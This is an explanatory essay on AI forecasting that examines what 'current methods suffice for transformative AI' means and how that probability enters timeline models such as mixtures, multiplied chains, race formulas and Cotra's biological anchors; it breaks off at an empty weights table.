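# How forecasters estimate the probability that current deep learning methods are enough for transformative AI

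## What the probability is about

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. People who try to forecast its date have to take a view, openly or not, on whether AI companies can build it by scaling up their current methods and refining them in ordinary ways, or whether the field still lacks an idea. Some forecasters estimate the probability that current methods are enough, called the sufficiency probability, or w. If w is 80%, the date depends mostly on growth in money, chips and data, which anyone can chart, whereas if w is 20%, it depends mostly on when somebody will have an insight that nobody has had yet.

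### The methods in use

A programmer can make a computer do a task by writing out every step, but for many tasks nobody knows the steps. For example, it is hard to write down what makes a picture a picture of a dog. The alternative is to train a neural network, a large web of simple arithmetic units joined by adjustable numbers. Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* describes how a network learns to tell dogs from cats. The network starts in a random state. It receives a labelled photograph and produces a guess, and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the right answer a little more likely next time. After a million photographs, the network can tell the animals apart, though nobody gave it a rule. Training takes computation, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation). Bigger networks need more computation for each example, and tasks where each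 attempt takes a long time also need more.

Deep learning is the training of neural networks that have many layers. LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss its history in *Learning Abstractions*. Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who later shared the Turing Award for the work, revived neural networks about fifteen years ago and rebranded them as "deep learning". Within eighteen months of the first papers showing a gain in speech recognition, practically every speech recogniser on a mobile phone used a neural network. The transformer, a network design built on attention, followed in 2017. With attention, the network compares the parts of its input with one another and gives more weight to those relevant to the part it is processing.

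Nearly every current large language model (LLM) is a transformer trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. No one has to label the examples, since the text already contains the answer. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. LeCun says he was surprised that such simple prediction worked so well for text. He had spent at least ten years on the same idea for video, which turned out to be much harder.

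Scaling means using bigger networks, more data and more computation. In its introduction to *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), the software company Antithesis defines the scaling hypothesis as the belief that scaling alone will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has held a similar view since 2017. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports that he summarized it in February 2026 by saying that ingenuity and new methods matter little compared with computing power, data and length of training.

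More recently the companies have added reinforcement learning on reasoning. Reinforcement learning trains a system on results. In a game such as Go, the system plays a full game, and the training procedure then assigns credit or blame for the result to individual moves. For chatbots, people at first rated the answers. When the answer is a program or a mathematical proof, as LeCun points out, a computer can check it, so training no longer has to wait for a person to rate it. The companies combine this with chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers and so uses more computation on hard questions than on easy ones.

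### A forecast is a curve

Forecasters usually give a curve F(t), the probability that transformative AI has arrived by year t, rather than a single year. They may report the whole curve or only a few points on it. The median is the year in which F reaches 50%. The 90th percentile, the year in which F reaches 90%, is the usual measure of the distribution's late tail. If the curve levels off below 100%, the remaining probability is the never-arrives mass, the probability that transformative AI never arrives.

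Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which estimates the cost of training transformative AI by comparison with animal brains, gives a curve of this kind. Karnofsky reports its probabilities as more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 (the median) and about 80% by 2100. The remaining 20% covers both arrival after 2100 and no arrival at all, and the reported figures don't separate the two. The 90th percentile therefore falls after 2100, or doesn't exist if the probability of no arrival is more than 10%. Some forecasters quote a median that assumes transformative AI arrives by 2100, which gives an earlier date. On Cotra's curve, that median would be the year in which F reaches 40%, half of 80%, or roughly 2050 if one draws a straight line between the reported points.

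That curve combines two scenarios, one where current methods work and one where they don't, and their medians can be decades apart. The sufficiency probability is the weight given to the first scenario, not a point on the curve.

### Four claims in one phrase

"Current methods suffice" sounds like a single proposition. People use it for at least four:

1. The deep learning claim: the first AGI will use deep learning.
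2. The language model claim: the first AGI will be a scaled-up language model.
3. The any-price claim: today's algorithms would produce AGI given enough computation and data, whatever the bill.
4. The race claim: current methods will get there before anything else does.

A scaled-up language model is a deep learning system, so the language model claim implies the deep learning claim and can never deserve a higher probability. It also implies the any-price claim, or very nearly. If a language model does turn out to be the first AGI, then some finite amount of computation and data was enough. (The "very nearly" is there because engineers will have improved the algorithms along the way, and a strict reader could object that the improved ones are no longer today's.)

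Neither implication holds in reverse. The first AGI could use deep learning and a new idea that scale could not have replaced. The deep learning claim would then be true, but the other three may all be false. Or today's algorithms could be capable of AGI, but only at a price nobody will ever pay, and a cheaper method is used instead.

The meaning of the race claim depends on what "current methods" covers. If the phrase means language models, the race claim is almost the same as the language model claim, and if it means deep learning in general, it is almost the same as the deep learning claim. The remaining difference is the chance that nobody builds AGI. People who talk about "the first AGI" usually assume that there will be one, but the race claim does not depend on that assumption. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving, and gives the first AGI a 30% chance of being a language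 model if it does arrive, should give the race claim for language models 0.3 × 0.8, or 24%.

This is why one person can put 95% on deep learning and 30% on a scaled-up language model without contradiction. The 95% is not an eccentric figure; it was the median of 267 forecasters on the platform Metaculus, on a question from Matthew Barnett, in *Will the first AGI be based on deep learning?*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the person splits the possibilities like this, taking it for granted that AGI arrives:

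| How the first AGI comes about | Probability | Uses deep learning? | Scaled-up language model? | Would today's algorithms have worked at some price? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A language model, scaled up and refined | 30% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deep learning plus a new idea that only made it cheaper | 35% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Deep learning plus a new idea that scale could not replace | 30% | Yes | No | No |
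| Something other than deep learning | 5% | No | No | No |
| Total of the "yes" rows | | 95% | 30% | 65% |

This person could honestly give the probability that current methods suffice as 95%, 65%, 30% or 24%, depending on which claim the question refers to. The difference between 95% and 30% is the probability that an insight is missing but would be a development of deep learning. Only the any-price claim distinguishes the cases where that insight is necessary, which are about half of them, from those where it is useful but not necessary.

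Of the four, the any-price claim is the hardest to test, because the price can be absurd. Karnofsky's 2021 summary of Cotra's biological anchors model considers a network ten times the size of a human brain, trained on tasks where each attempt takes days, weeks or months of thinking. He puts the cost at around a million trillion dollars, far more than the wealth of the world. The model estimates a date by projecting cheaper computation and richer AI companies until the companies can afford the training. A more extreme case assumes about as much computation as all the animals in history have performed, enough to repeat natural selection. A person could accept the any-price claim because of that case and still expect another method to produce transformative AI long before language models do.

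A value of w is therefore of little use without the dates that go with it. If w is the probability of the any-price claim, the curve for the "sufficient" branch has to run late enough for somebody to afford the training, unless a cheaper method arrives first. If w is the probability of the race claim, that branch contains only the worlds where current methods reach transformative AI first, and the dates in those worlds will tend to be early. Combining the higher probability of the any-price claim with the early dates of the race claim makes transformative AI look nearer than either claim supports.

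Money may also not be enough to get the necessary data. Karnofsky grants that somebody has to arrange the trial and error so that the system gets a huge number of attempts at the task that matters, and that this could prove prohibitively hard. A system can make a million attempts at writing short programs because they are easy to check, but it gets very few attempts at original research that takes a year to judge. A forecaster therefore has to decide whether a world with unlimited computers but without this trial-and-error data counts for or against the any-price claim.

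### The ladder of generality

"Current methods" can mean neural networks, deep learning, transformers, or language models with reasoning training. Each of these is, broadly, a special case of the one before, so a narrower definition gives an equal or lower probability that the first AGI will use current methods. Scott Alexander's essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, presents the steps as an evolutionary tree: neural networks in the 1950s, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer in 2017, chatbots trained on human ratings in 2022, and chain of thought in 2024. Alexander asks how recent a common ancestor AGI and today's chatbots will have.

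Alexander thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the human brain is one, and will probably use deep learning, since that seems a reasonable way to get the brain's sort of learning onto computer hardware. The argument from the brain is weaker than it looks, because it shows only that some network of neurons can be intelligent. Artificial networks, trained the way engineers train them, may not be similar enough to the brain for the same to be true of them. Alexander concedes that the analogy is inexact.

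LeCun has said repeatedly through 2026 that language models will not lead to human-like intelligence, and he chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded to pursue an alternative. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that he made the claim there in April, and Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that he made it again at Sciences Po in September. He gives Manyika a technical reason. A language has a finite number of words, so a model that cannot know which word comes next can still assign each one a probability. He argues that there is no workable equivalent for the next frame of a video, because there are too many possible frames, most of their detail cannot be predicted from what came before, and a distribution over all of them is mathematically intractable.

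LeCun would change what the network predicts. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder turns the input into an abstract description that leaves out unpredictable detail, and another part of the network predicts the next description from the current one. The two parts learn together. Training can fail through collapse, in which the encoder produces the same description for every input, making prediction trivial and useless. If training works, the result can serve as a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an imagined action. A machine could then plan by searching for actions that lead to a goal state. LeCun objects that language models produce one word after another without any such search, or with a primitive version in which the model writes many answers and a second network picks the best.

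LeCun would keep much of current deep learning. JEPA is a neural network, and Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* describes the proposal as a version of self-supervised learning. He may not even give up the transformer, because he objects to the training target and the way answers are generated, and engineers can train transformers on other targets. Someone who shares his view could assign a probability near one to the claim that deep learning is enough and near zero to the claim that language models are enough.

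LeCun thinks the missing piece is large. He says "a few conceptual breakthroughs" are needed, and CNIL's *From language models to world models* quotes him calling AI that understands the physical world a third revolution, after deep learning and chatbots. At Brown he said that within five years researchers might, at the very best, be convinced that they were on a good path. Even so, a missing piece that large need not mean a very long delay. Alexander estimates that an advance as big as the transformer will take about nine more years, extrapolating from how long ago the last such advances were made.

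Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks are not enough by themselves. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he calls language models "just one form of deep learning" and says that the field is not dead. He asks for hybrids that use neural networks to recognise patterns and classical AI, in which programmers write explicit rules and procedures, to help with planning and reasoning. As evidence, he cites a Tufts University experiment on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of pieces between pegs. A hybrid succeeded in 95% of attempts at the three-piece version, against 34% for the best of the purely neural robot models. On a four-piece version that it had not seen before, the hybrid succeeded in 78% of attempts and the neural models in none.

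Marcus admits that the hybrid was purpose-built. A system with a planner suited to one puzzle should beat a general network at that puzzle, and the result leaves open whether a larger or differently trained network would learn to plan. *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic* (Belle and Marcus, 2026) also reaches a milder conclusion than Marcus's reputation suggests. It calls hybrids the most promising path to systems that combine pattern recognition with robust reasoning, but it doesn't claim that no other approach could work.

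The two sceptics, LeCun and Marcus, would both give the language model claim a low probability, but they agree on little else. LeCun has called neurosymbolic methods "incompatible" with the way neural networks learn, Scientific American reports, and Richard Sutton, another Turing Award winner, told the same reporters that adding hand-made symbols is probably a mistake. Marcus's probability for the deep learning claim would depend on whether a hybrid system counts as "based on" deep learning, the wording Metaculus uses. A hybrid plainly uses deep learning, but reasonable people could disagree about whether it is based on it.

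Marcus has recently made it harder to say what counts as "current deep learning methods". In a November 2026 interview described by Infobae, he says that companies have been surrounding their models with conventional programming since late 2023 and won't admit it. Engineers call this programming the harness. It passes information to the model, carries out the model's requests, and manages permissions, tools and memory. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the harness of its coding assistant, Claude Code, which had more than 500,000 lines in about 1,900 files and did not include the model itself. Researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of the code was infrastructure around a simple loop.

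Marcus counts all this as neurosymbolic AI. If he is right, the companies have already moved beyond pure language models, and "current methods" now include the ingredient he said was missing. A forecaster who counts the harness as ordinary refinement could agree with Marcus about every system on the market and still report a much higher w. The line count can't settle their disagreement, because it measures how much code people wrote and leaves out the abilities the model learned in training.

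### The bar for "transformative"

So far AGI has stood in for transformative AI, but forecasters use several tests for transformative AI, and the choice of test changes w even when nothing else changes. Karnofsky's test is AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. Others require a system that can do any job a person could do remotely from a computer. A lower bar is the automation of AI research alone, on the theory that the rest would follow quickly; Cotra moved towards this test in 2022. AI research is mostly work that people can do remotely, so methods that could automate all remote work could also automate AI research, but the converse does not hold. A forecaster must therefore give current methods at least as high a probability of clearing the research bar as of clearing the remote-work bar.

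How much higher depends on where one thinks current methods are weak. LeCun's favourite examples are physical. In Seoul in October 2026 he pointed out that no company has a car that drives itself everywhere, while a teenager learns to drive in hours. In the same talk, reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) on the Chinese site 凤凰网, he also said that language models do very well at programming and mathematics because those involve predictable sequences. At the VivaTech fair he called them superhuman at some coding, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

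Programming and mathematics are a large part of AI research, and they are the areas where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. A reader could therefore accept everything LeCun says about cars and robots, give current methods a very low chance of doing all human work, and still give them a fair chance of automating AI research. LeCun would probably disagree. He told Manyika that he expects AI to serve for a long time as a staff of diligent research assistants while people decide what to work on, a choice that no automatic checker scores.

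Under the lower bar, current methods can also be enough even if an insight is missing. Suppose they can automate AI research but could never, at any scale, run a laboratory or a building site. The automated researchers might find the insight needed for that wider work, and a forecaster using the research bar would count current methods as sufficient. Under the remote-work bar, the same world could count as a failure of current methods. The research bar has its own weakness, because automated research may not lead to a transformed world. Experiments on large models need computing power as well as ideas, so a laboratory with a thousand times the researchers and the same number of chips may progress much less than a thousand times faster. A forecaster who adopts the low bar gets a higher w, but then has to show that AI that clears it would change the world as much as the industrial revolution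 did.

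## Choosing a structure for the forecast

After defining w and how much AI has to change the world to count as transformative, a forecaster still has to decide how w enters the curve F(t). Even with the same inputs, the choice of formula can change the answer by ten percentage points. Forecasters can average over several hypotheses, split the future into two branches, multiply the probabilities of a chain of necessary steps, or estimate when current methods and new ones would each produce transformative AI and take the earlier date.

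### Averaging over hypotheses

In a mixture, the forecaster lists the ways transformative AI might come about, gives each a probability p, and draws a separate curve for each. The forecast is the weighted average:

F(t) = p₁·F₁(t) + p₂·F₂(t) + … + pₙ·Fₙ(t)

The hypotheses have to be mutually exclusive, and their probabilities have to add up to 100%. If they meet both conditions, the formula is a basic rule of probability, so any error must come from the list of hypotheses, their weights or the curves.

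Cotra's biological anchors model, which she wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is a mixture of hypotheses, called anchors, about how much computation it takes to train transformative AI. Cotra gives each anchor a weight. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Biological Anchors* puts the model's median at 2052, about three years earlier than Karnofsky does.

David Roodman, who reviewed a draft of Cotra's report in April 2020, objected to the averaging. He argued that all the frameworks in principle measure the same thing, and that averaging them discards the information that they should agree. A strict Bayesian with several uncertain measurements of one quantity would multiply the distributions point by point and rescale the result to add up to one.

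Averaging and multiplying the distributions can give very different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one framework estimates that training will take 10³⁰ FLOP and another estimates 10³⁶, each with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. Averaging them with equal weights produces two humps, with only about 2% of the probability between 10³² and 10³⁴. Multiplying them produces a single hump at 10³³, with 84% of the probability in that range. Roodman acknowledged that the multiplied result looks weird, but explained that it centres on the least unlikely value, given everything we know.

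Multiplying probability distributions is right for combining readings from two thermometers in one room, but wrong for combining rival theories such as Cotra's anchors. Under one anchor, a network might be able to learn from tasks that take seconds, while under another it might need tasks that take months. The two cannot both describe the first transformative AI, so it makes no sense to require them to agree, and multiplying them puts nearly all the probability on an amount of training compute that neither supports. This objection applies even more strongly to w, because "current methods are enough" and "an insight is missing" contradict each other by definition.

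This answer doesn't address Roodman's further point, that forecasters should look for one framework that could reconcile the others more than they should multiply mechanically. He came to favour a model with two levels of training. At the inner level, a single network learns, as an animal does while it grows up. At the outer level, researchers search through possible network designs, as evolution searched through possible animals, and each complete run of the inner level counts as one step of the outer search. On this view, an animal's lifetime of learning and the evolution of its species are both parts of the total computation required, so it is a mistake to list them as rival hypotheses.

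### Two branches

The simplest mixture that uses w has two hypotheses:

F(t) = w·A(t) + (1 − w)·B(t)

Let w be the probability that current methods suffice for transformative AI. A(t) is the chance that transformative AI arrives by year t if they do, and B(t) is the chance that it arrives by then if an insight is missing. Suppose w is 0.8 and, ten years from now, A is 60% and B is 30%. The probability that transformative AI arrives within ten years is then 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 54%.

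This form lets a forecaster base A on trends in spending, chips and algorithms, and B on how long discoveries take. It also helps to locate disagreements. Two people who share these curves but differ by 0.4 over w will differ by 12 points about year ten, because the difference in w is multiplied by the gap between A and B, which is 30 points in that year. If they differ by much more than 12 points, they must also disagree about the curves.

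### A chain of necessary steps

Instead of asking which world we are in, a forecaster can ask what has to happen, and multiply:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the probability of one step, given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, used a chain of ten steps. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for an Open Philanthropy contest whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. The contest set a high bar for AGI, roughly AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took human cost to be $25 an hour and required the systems to be already at work on a large scale. They also ran the chain for 2100.

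| Step, given the steps above it | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| Someone finds a way for AI to learn faster than people | 40% | Not applicable |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots in quantity | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 99% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
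| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression does not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.4% | 41% |

The 16% for running costs lowers the overall estimate the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP per second, and they think it 80% likely that AGI will need between a ten-thousandth of that and ten thousand times as much. They estimate that today's chips are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains, and expect them to improve by no more than about a hundredfold within 15 years. On these estimates, AGI becomes cheap enough only if its software needs far less computation than they attribute to the brain.

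Their 40% for fast learning reflects how slowly some kinds of experience accumulate. AlphaZero could play 44 million games of chess in nine hours because a computer can simulate the board and work out who won. A self-driving car has to collect much of its experience on real roads, and many human jobs are more like driving than like chess. The figure for war is a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, multiplied by a roughly 75% chance that such a war would delay transformative AI past the deadline.

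This chain does not include w. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe the fundamental algorithms as currently missing, so their 60% is the chance that somebody finds them in time. Someone who gives current methods an 80% chance of being enough could keep the 60% for the case where they are not, and would then put the first step at 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 92%. With the other nine steps unchanged, even this large a change of mind about whether an insight is missing would raise the product only from 0.4% to 0.6%.

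But the other nine would probably change too. Efficient algorithms would make AI cheaper to run, reduce the number of chips it needs and probably make robots easier to control, so if one technical step succeeds, the others are more likely to. The formula allows for this if the forecaster supplies truly conditional probabilities. But people find it difficult to imagine a world where six unlikely things have already happened, and tend to give the odds for the world they live in. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by treating it as six stages with a 50% chance each. A candidate who has survived five of those stages probably has a better than 50% chance of surviving the sixth.

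They reply that their own numbers are conditional. For instance, they assume that a world on its way to transformative AI builds chip factories and power plants far faster than they would otherwise expect, and that it faces higher risks of war and regulation. They also advise readers who think that some steps succeed or fail together to keep the estimate for the least likely one and set the rest to 100%. Doing this with the five technical steps leaves only the 16%, and multiplying it by the 38% chance of avoiding all five derailments gives 6%. That is 15 times the published figure, though only the assumed dependence between the technical steps has changed.

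The war step shows how easily forecasters can use an unconditional probability where they need a conditional one. Most of the risk comes from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. But an earlier step in the chain already has chip production growing massively, and by then Taiwan might matter much less. When critics raised this, the pair accepted that they had perhaps anchored too much on where the factories are today.

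Another complaint is that the chain treats substitutes as separate requirements. A better algorithm can make up for a shortage of chips, and a very capable AI could do useful work with clumsy robots. Suppose that five independent scores are each as likely to be above average as below, with the same spread on both sides. Their total will be above average half the time, but all five will be above average only one time in 32. If the outcome depends on the total, a chain that requires every score to be high will underestimate its probability. Making the probabilities conditional doesn't fix this, because the chain still requires every score to be high.

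Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answer that they chose generic steps that don't assume any particular algorithm, and that the only technology they firmly commit to is semiconductor chips. Their 16% for the cost step also combines a wide range of software needs with a range of hardware progress, so good software can compensate for poor hardware within that step. This is a fair defence of the cost step, but it is less convincing for the whole chain, because fast learning, robots and chip production must each still succeed.

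The list of derailments is also one-sided. A war or a depression could slow AI down, but an international race to build it, an investment boom, or an expensive early AGI that made key scientific breakthroughs could speed it up. When critics gave each of these three a 5% chance of putting an otherwise late world back on schedule, the total probability rose from 0.4% to more than 14%. Even 1% each would bring it to about 3%. The two authors agreed that they had allotted no probability to such events, and that including them leads to much higher numbers. The 5% figures are probably generous, though, because on the original estimates most worlds miss 2043 by decades, and it would take an extraordinary boom to make up that time.

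The number of steps can also push a forecast down. Ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%, and a forecaster can always add another. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that any framework of ten multiplied probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they offer their 41% estimate for 2100 as evidence that theirs can also produce high ones. That estimate shows that their 2043 estimate is low partly because of the deadline, not only because of the number of steps. But they reached the 41% by dropping one step and raising the probabilities of the others, so it doesn't show that either estimate is right.

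Long chains can work in some cases. Online shops estimate how many visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who get through each stage. This works well enough because they have records of thousands of earlier visitors, but nobody has such records for AGI.

### A race between methods

The two-branch formula has a milder form of the same fault, since it ignores the chance that researchers find a substitute even if current methods are enough. Suppose current methods would be very expensive even if they were enough, so that A is only 20% by year ten, while B is still 30%. The formula gives 22% when w is 0.8 and 30% when w is zero. Learning that current methods are enough would therefore lower the forecast, even though researchers would be just as free to find something better.

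In a race, current methods and new ones develop at the same time, and transformative AI arrives on whichever date comes first. A now covers only arrival through current methods, and B is the chance that a new method gets there by year t, whether or not it was needed. If current methods are enough, transformative AI misses the deadline only when both routes miss it, which has probability (1 − A)(1 − B). The forecast becomes:

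F(t) = w·[1 − (1 − A)(1 − B)] + (1 − w)·B

With the earlier values (w = 0.8, A = 60%, B = 30%), the chance that both routes miss year ten is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 72%. The forecast is then 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.3, or about 64%, compared with 54% without the race. The difference of about ten points is w·B·(1 − A), the probability that current methods would eventually work but have not done so by year ten, and a new method has.

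The race therefore matters most when current methods are adequate but slow. In the expensive case, with A at 20%, it raises the forecast from 22% to 41%. It also means that a higher w can no longer make the forecast later.

Multiplying (1 − A) by (1 − B) assumes that the two routes succeed or fail independently, which they probably don't. A war or a chip shortage would delay both. If the routes overlapped as much as these numbers allow, new methods would succeed by year ten only in worlds where current methods did too, and the forecast would return to 54%. If they overlapped as little as possible, it would be 78%. As long as scaling works, it may also draw money, researchers and computers away from other approaches. If this cut the chance of a new method to 10% in the worlds where current methods are enough, the forecast would fall to 57%.

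The forecaster also has to check which claim w refers to. The race formula works when w is the probability of the any-price claim, because that claim can be true even if another method arrives first. When w is the probability of the race claim, 1 − w already includes the worlds where a new method arrives first, so the race formula would count them twice. The two-branch formula is the right one in that case, with each curve drawn for the worlds where that route comes first.

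In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's model partly because he thought it dated transformative AI too late, whether or not deep learning succeeds quickly. Alexander's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, explains the reasoning. If deep learning succeeds quickly, transformative AI comes early. If it would not succeed until the 2050s, many people will spend the intervening decades looking for another method, and somebody will probably find one. Yudkowsky did not think a better estimate of algorithmic progress could repair the model, because he expected a change of method too large to count as a gain in efficiency. Alexander compares this change to the aeroplane, which people could build in 1920 but not in 1900.

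Suppose current methods are certain to be enough for transformative AI and have a 50% chance of producing it by 2052, while a new method has an independent 30% chance of producing it by then. Under the race formula, the chance that at least one succeeds by 2052 is 1 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 65%, so the median must fall before 2052. Whenever two routes both have a real chance of coming first, the combined median is earlier than the median for either route alone.

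The combined date is not necessarily earlier than a published forecast. The published curve for current methods may be too optimistic, for example if training turns out to need much more computation than its author assumed, and adding a second route might not make up for that. Adding a race also risks counting the same progress twice. Cotra's model already includes steady improvement in algorithms, so B has to cover only methods that this improvement leaves out.

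Alexander thinks the either-or argument was "basically on the mark". Forecasts now put transformative AI well before the 2050s, and he attributes the shift to deep learning, since no new paradigm has appeared. He sees a jump around 2024, when companies began to let models use more computation while answering, but he doesn't think it is big enough to be the change that Yudkowsky predicted. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so the argument has so far been borne out only by forecasts. Those forecasts moved mainly because Cotra had underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, which is an error in the curve for current methods. The extra term in the formula, which represents the possibility that a different method will produce transformative AI first, has not yet visibly affected the forecast date.

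## Assigning weights to hypotheses: the biological anchors model

Probability theory does not determine the weights in a mixture, so forecasters must choose them. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) chose hers one at a time and gave reasons for each, so her report shows how a forecaster can turn a view about current methods into a number. She asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and network designs of 2020. She allowed researchers two to five years to design the training, and assumed that they would have whatever data and simulated worlds they needed. She treated the question of when anyone could afford that much computation separately.

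### What each anchor assumes

Two of Cotra's six anchors are based on the computation that went into producing a human mind. The lifetime anchor counts the computation one brain performs while a person grows up. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds (32 years), the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about a thousand, partly because artificial networks learn from far more experience than people do. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on roughly 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft, trained on 10,000 lifetimes of play. Babies may also be born with some sense of faces, objects and language, which a network has to learn from scratch.

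The evolution anchor is the total computation that animals' nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. Cotra treated the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm whose neurons perform about 10⁴ FLOP per second. If 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time, together they performed 10²⁵ FLOP per second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution.

For the three neural network anchors, Cotra used the brain only to set the size of the model. She assumed that it would perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her estimate for a brain. (A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second.) She gave it about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, because existing networks have a similar ratio of parameters to computation. The cost of training is then:

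Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation per subjective second, and P is the number of parameters. H, the effective horizon length, is how much experience the model needs to get one useful learning signal, and K·P^α is the number of signals training takes. In a worked example, Cotra set K to 1,700 and α to 0.8, so a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times as many signals.

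The example is a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She supposed this would take a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with at least 3 billion parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. People need hours of play to get good at a new game, so she set the horizon at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. Training would then take 3,600 × 10¹¹ × 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8, or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which she priced at $200 million. She was not surprised that nobody had built such a model, since it would have been very expensive and had little value.

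Cotra was most uncertain about the horizon length, which is roughly how long it takes to find out whether a model did well. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after every word, while a model that runs a company might get no feedback on a decision for months. The three neural network anchors differ only in their horizon length. The short horizon runs from one second to 17 minutes, the medium horizon from there to about 12 days, and the long horizon from 12 days to 32 years. Training compute is proportional to the horizon length, so a horizon a thousand times longer requires a thousand times more compute.

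Cotra argues for long horizons because a transformative model would have to pick up new skills about as efficiently as a person. The standard procedure for training networks is far less efficient, and decades of use have not improved it dramatically. Training would therefore have to produce a model with its own, better way of learning, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution did this for animals, but its only signal of how well an animal learned was whether the animal survived and bred, and that signal came about once a generation. Generations lasted months or years, and training a model to learn well might need signals just as far apart.

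Cotra also listed ways to avoid this problem. People can reward a step immediately because they know it will help later. Engineers can train a model on short steps of reasoning, chain many steps together to reach a decision, and then train the model to imitate the result. The companies' later training on chain of thought partly resembles this method. OpenAI's bot for Dota, a battle game that takes about 20 minutes to play, became very strong with a horizon of about two minutes because it fought well enough to make up for mediocre strategy.

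How much compute these shortcuts save depends on how much long experience a model still needs. Suppose that a fraction q of the training data goes to skills that take one second, the same fraction of the remainder to skills that take ten times as long, and so on up to 32 years. Nobody knows what q is, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years and multiplies the compute needed for training by about 150,000.

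The genome anchor assumes a long horizon and brain-sized computation but only about 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. The intuition is that evolution searched through compact recipes for brains, a far smaller space than all possible brains. Cotra doubted that researchers could quickly design such a network, which would perform millions of operations per parameter, compared with between one and a hundred in ordinary networks. The video game example was also evidence against the anchor. A mouse's genome is about as long as a human's, and if genome length set the number of signals, a model that learned games like a person would cost only two or three million dollars. Researchers had tried to get models to learn that way without success. She found the anchor more plausible as a rough guide to how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons.

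### Removing what was already affordable

Some of these curves gave a non-negligible probability to amounts of computation that companies had already bought or could easily have bought. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost around $1 million. Cotra reasoned that if that much were enough for transformative AI, some company would already have built it, or at least something with a massive effect on the economy. She therefore set the probability of anything below 10²³ FLOP to zero and left the probabilities above 10²⁷ unchanged. Between the two, she applied a discount that shrank as computation increased, so that 10²⁵, the midpoint in powers of ten, kept half its probability.

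This removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability, about 10% of the short-horizon anchor's, and less than 5% of each other anchor's. The lifetime anchor's median rose from about 10²⁷ to 10²⁸.

A hypothesis that assigned 30% of its probability to something false should also lose weight relative to the other hypotheses. Bayes' rule multiplies its weight by 0.7, then rescales all the weights so that their total is unchanged. If the six anchors had started at 16.7% each, and we ignore the small losses, the lifetime anchor would fall to 12.5% and the short-horizon anchor to 16.1%, while the other four would rise to 17.9%. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5%, so most of her scepticism about it had other causes. She described the cut as almost a factor of two against it, which is rather more than a 30% loss justifies.

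Her other objections were stronger. The lifetime anchor could be right only if a model much smaller than a human brain were enough, or if researchers found a way, within a few years, for a large model to learn about as efficiently as a child. It would also mean that investors in 2020 had greatly underpriced AI companies, which would have needed only a few hundred million dollars to build transformative AI.

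### How she set the weights

| Hypothesis | Median cost in 2020 (FLOP) | Weight | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
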